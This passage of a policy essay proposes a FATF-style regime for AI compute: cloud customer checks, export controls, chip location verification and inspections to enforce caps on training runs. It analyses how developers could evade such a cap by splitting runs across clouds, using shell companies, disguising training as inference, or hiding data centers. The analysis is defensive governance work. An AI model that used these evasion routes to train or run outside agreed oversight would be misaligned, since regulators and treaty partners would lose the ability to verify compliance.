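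The criticism of the definition was right, but the problem is easy to fix. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) recommended identity checks only for customers who use a large amount of compute. Allison and Triolo likewise expected the reporting of AI training to affect only a handful of foreign companies at first. Some of the information would be harder to get, though. They noted that a cloud company would have to rely on customers to describe their own safety tests and past security breaches.

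The complaint about unclear tests applies mainly to the November rule. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator with ten data centers that share backups has to decide whether they form a "unified whole", and may separate its Chinese customers from the rest to be safe. The firm also says BIS makes "contestable" statements about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has reason to resent those statements. BIS can answer individual questions in advance, which banks can seldom expect from their examiners, but its small staff would have to answer quickly.

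The objection about lost sales has had the most effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

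Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese companies would reduce the American share of the cloud market, push customers toward less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own chips. If a ban drives Chinese customers to a Chinese cloud, the American government can no longer see or stop what they do there. Heim and Egan preferred to bar particular companies and keep monitoring the rest.

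Supporters of the new rule answer that these customers are rivals the United States has good reason to slow down. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." That is hard to reconcile with the January rule on H200s. But the argument about lost sales is also weaker while advanced chips are scarce, because a data center that turns away a Chinese customer can usually find another buyer. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand.

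### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips as it controls exports. It would give the agency clearer authority over a Chinese firm that rents chips in Virginia. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, and by spring the Senate was considering it. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that the law would succeed only with effective identity checks, because a cloud company can't refuse a barred customer it doesn't recognize.

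The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can sign, and measures how long the response takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up. If a chip supposedly in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometers from the server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 45 milliseconds to respond.

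The bill would also require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted, which is a limited version of the reporting duty that banks have.

Nvidia has opposed mandatory controls built into its chips, saying that "kill switches" and back doors would give hackers an opening. Its fear of losing customers was also realistic, since Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips had such features. But a location check doesn't need the power to switch a chip off. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could show customers roughly where their chips were, though a smuggler would leave it off. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

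## How a FATF-style scheme for AI compute would work

American export rules make chip sellers check some of their buyers, but no country yet applies the full set of banking duties to compute. Since 2023, researchers have proposed most of the missing parts. They disagree mainly about whether compute suppliers, government inspectors, or devices built into the chips should do the checking.

### What the proposals take from banking

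Egan and Heim copy the most from the FATF model. Under their 2023 plan, a cloud company would verify the identity and beneficial owners of every customer above a compute threshold, ask what the compute was for, and find out whether the customer meant to rent it to others. It would report customers who fit a high-risk profile that the government had defined in advance. Warning signs include money of unclear origin, a request for far more compute than the best current models need, and a home country on FATF's call-for-action list. The government could order the company to cut a customer off.

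They also draw a lesson from American bank reporting rules. Regulators did not enforce these rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports, along with more attempts by customers to evade reporting. A compute regulator that did not penalize violations in its first years could expect similarly low compliance.

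In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies. The companies would record who used how much compute, check customers' identities and what customers said about their work, slow or stop customers who broke the rules, and secure customers' models against theft. Banks do versions of the first three, but the fourth has no real counterpart in anti-laundering law. An agreement limiting training would still need it, because a thief who copies a finished model gets around the limit without training anything. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider's usual defenses would stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state.

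Both plans recommend an international body like FATF but leave its design open. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design for one, called the International AI Organization. Like FATF, it would judge governments rather than companies, and look at results as well as laws. It would certify states that passed, and they could then refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified states or to import goods made with AI from them. FATF treats a country as in good standing until it lists that country, but under this scheme a country would be uncertified until it passed.

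Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state that kept selling chips to outsiders would lose its own certificate. Punishing another state normally takes some trouble, and many governments leave it to others. Under this scheme, a government would instead have to go to some trouble to make an exception. But if one large market left, others might follow. The import ban also looks much harder to apply than the chip ban, because customs officers can count chips but can't tell which AI model helped design a car part.

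Inside each certified state, data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a license and would have to refuse to serve unlicensed AI developers. Like FATF, the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would therefore rely on private firms supervised by national regulators. It would keep international inspectors away from the leading developers, because inspectors could learn technical secrets and spread them. Small states could ask the organization to monitor firms for them, a service FATF does not offer.

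In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would rely far less on private firms. They want the United States and China to lead it, and expect each to assume the other is hiding chips. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

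Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of top speed, they would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the level that is banned. Limits this low would affect university laboratories and small companies as well as the largest developers, so the treaty would need many more inspectors than a scheme aimed at a few big customers.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would build much of the control into the chips. One device would stop a chip after a set number of operations, and another would make the chip need a license to run. They compare preventive measures like these with payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying the worker. Identity checks and a registry of chips would support the devices.

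### What a cloud company can see without reading customer data

A cloud company can estimate how much compute a customer has used without opening the customer's files. Its bills record how many chips the customer rented, what type they were and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly falsify those figures. Network equipment shows how much data moves among the chips and to the outside world, and power meters show whether the chips are busy. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that companies often collect such data already, to run their services better.

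The records also give clues about what the chips are being used for. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic among them and little to the internet. Chips that serve a chatbot exchange data with its users all day. The records don't show what data a model is learning from or what it will be able to do. To find out, the company would have to read the customer's code and data or use special hardware that is still in development.

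The amount of training compute follows from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and utilization is 40%. The total is

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

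A company that has only its billing records doesn't know the utilization, but it can assume 100% to calculate the most operations the customer could have performed, which is 7.7 × 10²⁵. If the agreement's cap is 10²⁶, the customer has not broken it.

But that conclusion depends on which peak speed is used. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same chips could have performed up to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, over the cap. Published estimates differ for similar reasons. Heim and colleagues wrote that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, while the formula with the 16-bit speed used here gives about 38,000. An agreement would have to fix a speed for each type of chip, or weight operations by their bit length, as the US measure of total processing performance does.

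The customer in the example would use 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $65 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate purchases of this size with a sales team, so the cloud company can ask questions before it provides any compute.

### The assembled scheme

Suppose states cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 US executive order. A scheme to enforce the cap could combine the proposals as follows.

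| Question | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Chip sellers, and anyone who controls more than about 1,000 advanced chips, including resellers and companies that use the chips themselves | Adapted: a bank's duties concern its customers |
| Which customers get full checks? | Those who rent enough chips to reach the cap within a year (about 8,000 H100s) or have used a tenth of the cap | Adapted: a bank identifies every customer |
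| What does the provider check? | Identity, beneficial owners, source of money, purpose and any subletting | Borrowed |
| What does it measure? | Operations, worked out from chips and hours | New |
| What triggers an automatic report? | Reaching either customer threshold | Borrowed from cash reports |
| What triggers a suspicion report? | Red flags, such as use that does not fit the stated purpose | Borrowed |
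| Who can order a cut-off? | The national AI unit, though the provider must pause a run that reaches the cap | New: anti-laundering law sets no limit on how much money a customer may move |
| Who reviews states? | Assessors from other states, who rate laws and results | Borrowed |
| What happens to states that fail? | Other states stop selling them advanced chips | Adapted: FATF relies mostly on banks' caution |
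| Who checks companies that use their own chips? | Inspectors | New to the banking model, taken from arms control |

The 1,000-chip limit comes from Trager and colleagues. A thousand H100s running at 40% of top speed would take almost ten months to reach a tenth of the cap on operations, and eight years to reach the full cap. Newer chips are faster, so regulators would do better to define the limit by the chips' total speed, which Trager and colleagues also mention as an option.

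The figure of 8,000 chips follows from the formula. It would trigger a report before the customer had used any compute, weeks sooner than waiting for the total to build up. The threshold of a tenth of the cap would catch customers who rent fewer chips for longer.

Egan and Heim recommend warnings at 50% and 80% of a compute threshold, and warnings at the same percentages would suit a cap. They expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use far less compute and a handful use far more. At the cap, the company would pause the work unless the customer could show that its total came from several permitted runs. The national AI unit could order an earlier stop, because it may have intelligence that the company lacks. A suspended customer would need the deadline and independent appeal already described.

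The scheme could adopt FATF's peer review with little change. Assessors could also borrow from the shell-company experiment by posing as suspicious customers and trying to rent 10,000 chips.

The thresholds would be harder to maintain than those in banking. Inflation tightens a fixed $10,000 threshold over time, but better training methods would loosen a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations by letting developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. If that continued for three years, about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ now, and governments would have to lower the 8,000-chip threshold to about 300. Cloud companies would then be checking many ordinary businesses, and the scheme's costs, like its duties, would begin to resemble those in banking. A sudden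 improvement in training methods could make the thresholds obsolete much faster.

### A run split among three clouds

The developer with 10,000 chips stayed under the cap. Suppose another developer wants to use 40,000 H100s for 90 days at the same utilization, which would take 1.23 × 10²⁶ operations, 23% more than the agreement allows. If it rented all the chips from one cloud company, that company would warn it on day 37 and again on day 59, then pause the run on day 74.

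To avoid this, the developer splits the work equally among three clouds and rents 13,333 chips from each, much as a launderer splits $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000.

| Day | Share of the cap in one cloud's records | Share of the cap in the pooled records |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10% | 30% |
| 37 | 17% | 51% |
| 59 | 27% | 81% |
| 74 | 34% | 101% |
| 90 | 41% | 123% |

No provider sees a breach, or even enough use to trigger the 50% warning. But each customer account has more than 8,000 chips, so all three companies file automatic reports on the first day. If the reports go to a common hub, its staff can see that one developer controls 40,000 chips and could reach the cap in about ten weeks. If providers had to report only when a customer reached a tenth of the cap, the staff would learn of the run on day 22.

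A developer could avoid automatic reports by spreading the work over 13 clouds, with about 3,100 chips on each. Heim and colleagues thought that finding more than ten providers with enough compute would be very hard, and that escaping notice would be even harder. They were probably right about the largest future runs. But dozens of smaller companies now rent out AI chips, and 3,100 is not many, so at this scale the harder part may be making 13 separate sites work together.

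The pooled total doesn't prove that any single run was forbidden. Developers try out many versions of a model, and Egan and Heim note that total use during development may be two to four times what the final training run takes. A developer whose final run used a lawful 4 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore have used 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ in all. The hub would have good reason to ask about such a total, but the developer might be able to explain it.

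Network records could help test the answer, because regular bursts of data among the three clouds would suggest a single run. But the bursts can be far apart. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained at scattered sites that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. That model was small, and nobody yet knows how well such methods work for the largest ones.

The developer could also use the clouds one after another, renting 40,000 chips from each for 30 days and moving the half-trained model between them. The only traffic between clouds would be two transfers of a large file. Each cloud would again count 41% of the cap. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation, which the 8,000-chip rule does.

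The agreement should also adopt the American rule that makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report. Researchers often use several clouds for legitimate reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips, so prosecutors would have to prove that the purpose was to avoid reporting. An internal email about staying below the threshold would be strong evidence, and rewards for whistleblowers, which Egan and Heim recommend, might encourage someone to disclose it.

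### Shell customers and disguised work

Pooling works only if the hub knows that the three customers are the same developer. If the developer rents the chips through three companies, registered in different countries and with different owners on paper, the hub's staff would see three customers at 41% of the cap each and have no reason to add up their use.

Each of those companies would still be spending about $86 million on chips, at $3 an hour. A new company spending that much with no products and no known investors should face the kind of inquiry that banks reserve for risky customers, including a commissioned intelligence report on its owners. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could also investigate such customers.

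A well-funded developer could respond by using established software companies with real offices and revenue as fronts. Investigators would then have to find the connection through payments, logins or data traffic. For example, if three customers claimed to be strangers but sent one another data every hour, that would be grounds for suspicion. Customers can fake much of the other evidence, including internet addresses, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI could make forged business documents more convincing.

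A very large developer may not need shell companies, because it can hide the forbidden run among its other work. Serving a popular chatbot from 40,000 H100s for 90 days at the same utilization takes as many operations as that run, and a cap on training would allow the chatbot. No one could tell from the chip-hours alone whether the developer had used them to serve users or to train a model.

Some researchers have tried to tell such jobs apart with software. Classifiers trained on an MIT data set of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI work across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using records such as how busy the chips were. But in such studies, researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against people trying to deceive them.

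A developer could disguise training by sending dummy data to the internet, using unusual number formats or leaving chips partly idle, but all of these waste compute. If the disguise made the run 20% longer, it would add about $52 million to a bill of $259 million. Heim and colleagues hope that such losses would make many disguises too expensive. They might deter a developer that only wants to avoid paperwork, but one that expected the forbidden model to put it far ahead of its rivals would probably pay.

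Heim and colleagues would also have customers declare what they planned to run, so that the cloud company could compare the declaration with its records. The comparison may miss a carefully disguised run. But if an employee later revealed the run, the false declaration would make it hard for the customer to claim an honest mistake.

### Compute that passes through no provider

In his April 2026 paper, Ansari objects that the comparison with banking leaves out compute that doesn't pass through an intermediary. If the developer buys its 40,000 chips and runs them in its own building, the duties in the table still apply, but the developer reports on itself.

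Ansari proposes building the controls in three layers. The first is national rules modeled on FATF, which come first because governments could apply many of them now. The second is export controls and chip tracking between states. The third is a treaty, modeled on nuclear safeguards, with inspections and controls built into chips.

The national rules would require the developer with its own building to make a declaration. The seller's records would show that the developer had bought 40,000 chips, and a location check could confirm roughly where they were. An inspector could then count the chips, look at the power records and use the formula to calculate the most operations the chips could have performed in 90 days, about 3.1 × 10²⁶. That is three times the cap, so the inspector would need to know what the chips had been doing.

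Under one proposed method, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to check that each copy led to the next. This could confirm a declared run, but the developer could leave another run undeclared, so inspectors would also have to examine records from a sample of the chips. Ansari says the method still needs research.

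H100s already contain counters that record operations. Engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's basic software, so they would be weak evidence against an owner willing to tamper with them. A sealed meter would be better, but it is years away.

The chip devices that Al Ramiah and colleagues favor would need no provider, but a limit on each chip can't enforce a limit on a training run. In the forbidden run, each of the 40,000 chips performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations, the same number as it would in 90 days of permitted work at the same utilization. A device would therefore also have to limit how many chips can work together. One design, called a fixed set, allows fast connections only within an approved group of chips. It would be much less useful if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

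Chips could also be licensed. In a design that Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. A government that suspected a forbidden run could slow the chips by declining to renew their licenses, without entering the building. It would need other evidence to know which licenses to withhold, and importing countries would have to accept that a foreign authority could disable their chips.

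Ansari is right that a treaty between rivals needs more than the reports of each side's own companies. The order in which he would build the scheme is less convincing. He puts inspections in the last layer, beside devices that may take six to eight years or more to be ready, yet he rates physical inspection as the only verification method governments could use today. Some of the largest AI developers train on their own chips. If governments began with duties on cloud companies and left inspections until the new devices were ready, they would check the customers who rent compute while some of the developers most able to break the cap reported on themselves.

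## Missed violations, false alarms and powerful states

The case for copying the banking system assumes that checks are worth having even if they miss some violators, and that outsiders can push governments into requiring the checks. Both assumptions are roughly true of money laundering in most countries, but much less certain for AI.

### When a single miss matters

Money laundering does harm roughly in proportion to its volume, so banks would do some good by turning away a tenth of all drug money, even if the rest got through. Governments can therefore defend the system while recovering well under 1% of criminal proceeds.

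Chip smuggling is similar up to a point. A thousand smuggled H100s would need about eight years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations, so an agency that stops half of such shipments is still useful. Smuggling becomes dangerous when one buyer can combine tens of thousands of chips. The harm from an undeclared rental also depends on its size. Little harm is done if a cloud company forgets to report a customer with 500 chips, but missing one with 30,000 may hide an entire forbidden run.

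A secret training run that breaks a ban is different, because one may be enough to defeat the agreement. The developer can copy the finished model without limit, and rivals who hear of it may stop complying too. Suppose five developers try, and the system has an independent 80% chance of catching each. It would catch four on average, which would be an excellent result for a bank regulator, but the chance of catching all five is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. To be 95% sure of catching all five, the system would need a 99% chance of catching each.

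How much one missed violation matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, so for them a single successful violation could be fatal. If governments only wanted time to test new models, one training run slightly over the cap would do limited damage. Governments can also make missed violations somewhat less dangerous by setting the cap well below the level they fear, as Scher and colleagues propose because nobody knows where the danger begins. But a lower cap brings more customers under suspicion, most of them innocent.

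### Four real violators among 204 alerts

Suppose cloud companies have 10,000 large customers, five of whom are breaking the agreement. The companies' checks flag 80% of violators and, by mistake, 2% of everyone else. They will flag four violators and about 200 honest customers, so only about 2% of the alerts will be right. Most alerts are wrong, even with a low false-alarm rate, because there are about 2,000 honest customers for every violator. If the companies suspended everyone they flagged, they would interrupt about 50 honest customers for each violator they stopped.

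Suppose inspectors visit all 204 customers, recognize 90% of the violators and wrongly accuse 1% of the honest customers. On average, they catch 3.6 violators and accuse two honest customers, so nearly two-thirds of their accusations are right. But they never visit the violator that the companies missed, and they sometimes clear one that the companies had caught, so the average number of violators who escape rises from 1 to 1.4.

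The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, the companies use a looser filter that flags 95% of violators and 10% of everyone else. In the other, inspectors visit every customer.

| Method | Inspections | Violators caught | Violators missed | Honest customers wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' checks alone | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Companies' checks, then inspection | 204 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
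| Looser checks, then inspection | 1,004 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Inspection of everyone | 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 100 |

If a team can inspect one customer a week, the second method needs about four teams, the third about 20 and the last about 190. The looser filter looks like the best trade-off if a missed violation would be very harmful, but it would still miss an average of 0.7 violators.

These invented figures apply only if the two checks fail independently. But a developer whose forged papers satisfied a cloud company has probably prepared for an inspector too. The inspector should therefore look at evidence other than those papers, such as the chips' power records.

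### Large training runs are few, costly and slow

The figure of 10,000 suspects is probably far too high. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. That is enough for at most about 2,500 customers to have 8,000 chips each, the threshold for full checks in the scheme above. The real number of such customers must be much smaller, because the biggest companies each hold many times more than 8,000 chips.

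Very few companies train the largest models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that governments could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He expected each to train such a model only once or twice a year, over several months and with a large share of its computing power. That makes at most about 20 training runs a year, few enough for inspectors to stay on site throughout. A long run also gives inspectors several chances to notice a violation. If they had a 40% chance of noticing it in any month, they would have a 78% chance over three months.

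This is a strong reply for runs that inspectors know about, but a developer planning a forbidden run has a strong reason to use a building that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into keeping monitored sites honest, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as violations come to require less compute.

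Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The table shows how hard smaller sites are to recognize and how long each would take to reach the cap when running at 40% of top speed. The last column assumes that training efficiency triples every year for three years, using the annual rate Scher and colleagues cite.

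| H100s at the site | What a satellite might see | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to do equivalent training in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | 10 months | 11 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years | 3.5 months |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 80 years | 3 years |

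A site near the limit of what satellites reliably detect could therefore break the cap within a year, and one that looks like a supermarket could do so in three years.

Larger sites could go undetected if they were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and some aircraft carriers have reactors of comparable power. A government could therefore run a very large site off the public grid. But intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests, and employees at any large site might talk.

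The developer also needs chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If someone could gather that million, it would be enough for about 30 runs at the cap, each using 32,500 chips for 90 days.

Duties on chip sellers would therefore do more against a secret run than duties on cloud companies, since a hidden site may have no cloud company to report it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if sellers and governments tracked every new chip into a monitored building, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. That search would still be hard, and governments would have to do most of it.

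### Who could press the United States or China

FATF's market pressure works on countries like Bosnia, but it is unlikely to make the United States correct the failings found in its 2026 evaluation. This problem would be central to an AI agreement, since the United States and China have most of the leading laboratories and much of the hardware.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would find it hard to use their hold on the chip supply chain to press Washington, because all three rely on American military support and their companies rely on American customers. China has more freedom to act, and in 2025 it showed that it was willing to restrict exports of rare-earth minerals. But using such restrictions to enforce an AI cap would risk a trade war over a training run in another country.

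The United States has the opposite problem with China. It already withholds its best chips, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could instead offer to supply them, as Belfield proposes doing for states whose AI regulation passes international inspection. But that offer becomes less valuable to China as its own chipmakers improve, and Beijing may doubt that a future US president would honor it.

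Each country could still gain something from the other's restraint. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A verified agreement would let the United States slow down without handing the lead to China, although Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its own lead. China would no longer have to fear falling too far behind to catch up. Their draft treaty would also make the two countries the only initial members of the governing council. In return, China would have to admit inspectors and accept limits that might leave it with fewer chips.

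Each side's main threat would be to resume training. This resembles arms control more than FATF, because the pressure comes from a rival's possible response rather than from banks or investors. The threat works only if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

Recent talks have stopped well short of such a bargain. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

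On November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI," his abbreviation for superintelligence (full remarks in IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, the US Treasury Secretary said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This shared position does not limit either country's training runs.

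### Whose side the companies would take

A cloud company that reports a forbidden training run might harm its own government, which may have ordered the run or may want the model. Banks seldom face this problem when they report a drug trafficker. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) observes that customer checks and usage reports depend on compute providers cooperating with the authorities. A company has little reason to report a run if the authorities would rather not know about it.

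A company that finds its own government breaking the agreement may have no legal way to tell anyone else. American law can forbid a company from revealing certain government demands for data, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work. An engineer who sent an international hub the details of a secret military AI run could go to prison in either country. A treaty could require governments to protect such reports, but a government that was breaking the treaty would be unlikely to comply.

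A company's loyalty to its home government matters less when the violator is from another country. TSMC can count the chips it makes for Nvidia, and South Korean firms know how much memory they ship to American customers. China would therefore have some evidence from non-American companies about American chips. The United States would have much less evidence of this kind about China's domestic chips, because SMIC, Huawei and China's cloud companies all answer to Beijing. As China replaces its remaining foreign suppliers, it also loses outside records that could show it was complying.

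Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would verify each other's enforcement. Nuclear inspections offer a partial answer, since inspectors test an operator's records instead of trusting them and compare a plant's design with the actual building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar design checks to make sure data centers have no hidden rooms full of chips, and security cameras to show whether anyone moves or tampers with the declared chips. A rival government would then not have to trust companies' reports, though the reports would still save inspectors a lot of time.

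### A club that widens or a treaty with inspectors

FATF began as a small group of like-minded governments and later expanded. Many researchers want AI governance to develop the same way. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposed agreements and found that people who want limits on training mostly favor treaties. Others think rivalry and slow ratification rule treaties out for now, and would rather build on voluntary standards and existing bodies.

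Belfield's plan is one version of the club. Allied governments would align their national rules, set up an agency to monitor them, and then sell advanced chips only to states that complied. He expects this to take years or decades. In his related plan for a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, agreements with adversaries come in the last phase.

A club of chip-supplying states already exists. The United States and eight partners, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, formed Pax Silica in December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The EU joined in June 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced. That month 35 countries signed a declaration on AI under the initiative, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In November ten states, including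 Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed another declaration. It aims to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

A club can thus grow quickly, but this one has almost the opposite aim from an agreement to limit AI. The June declaration committed its signers to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). China is not a member, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the November signers an "exclusive small circle." FATF eventually admitted Russia in 2003 and China in 2007, but it had not been founded to keep technology from them.

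The nuclear record also gives reasons to doubt that a club of allies could later bring in its main rival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI governance with nuclear governance. It takes one lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one account in the review, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On the same account, it is doubtful that the major powers yet share such an interest in restraining AI.

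Supporters of a treaty can reply that a club without China leaves out one of the two countries that matter most. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that includes both, with routine and surprise inspections and customer checks by cloud companies. They suggest an international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China also verify compliance by their own means, and would use sanctions against reluctant smaller states if benefits failed to persuade them.

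In a review, Hatz found many doubts about copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, AI changes faster than institutions do, and no AI disaster has united governments as Hiroshima did. Released model weights also pose a problem with no close nuclear parallel. However, one study in the review argues that verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear limits if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early.

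The choice between a club and a treaty should depend on the obligation. For chip tracking and customer checks, a club is worth starting now, because each new member closes off some smuggling routes even if others stay open. A ban on large training runs can't start with America's allies and expand, because a secret Chinese or American run could defeat it no matter how many other states had joined. It first needs a bargain between the United States and China, with inspectors both accept. Allied governments could prepare by inspecting one another's data centers, which would show how often inspectors miss a hidden run and how much they learn about a company's secrets.
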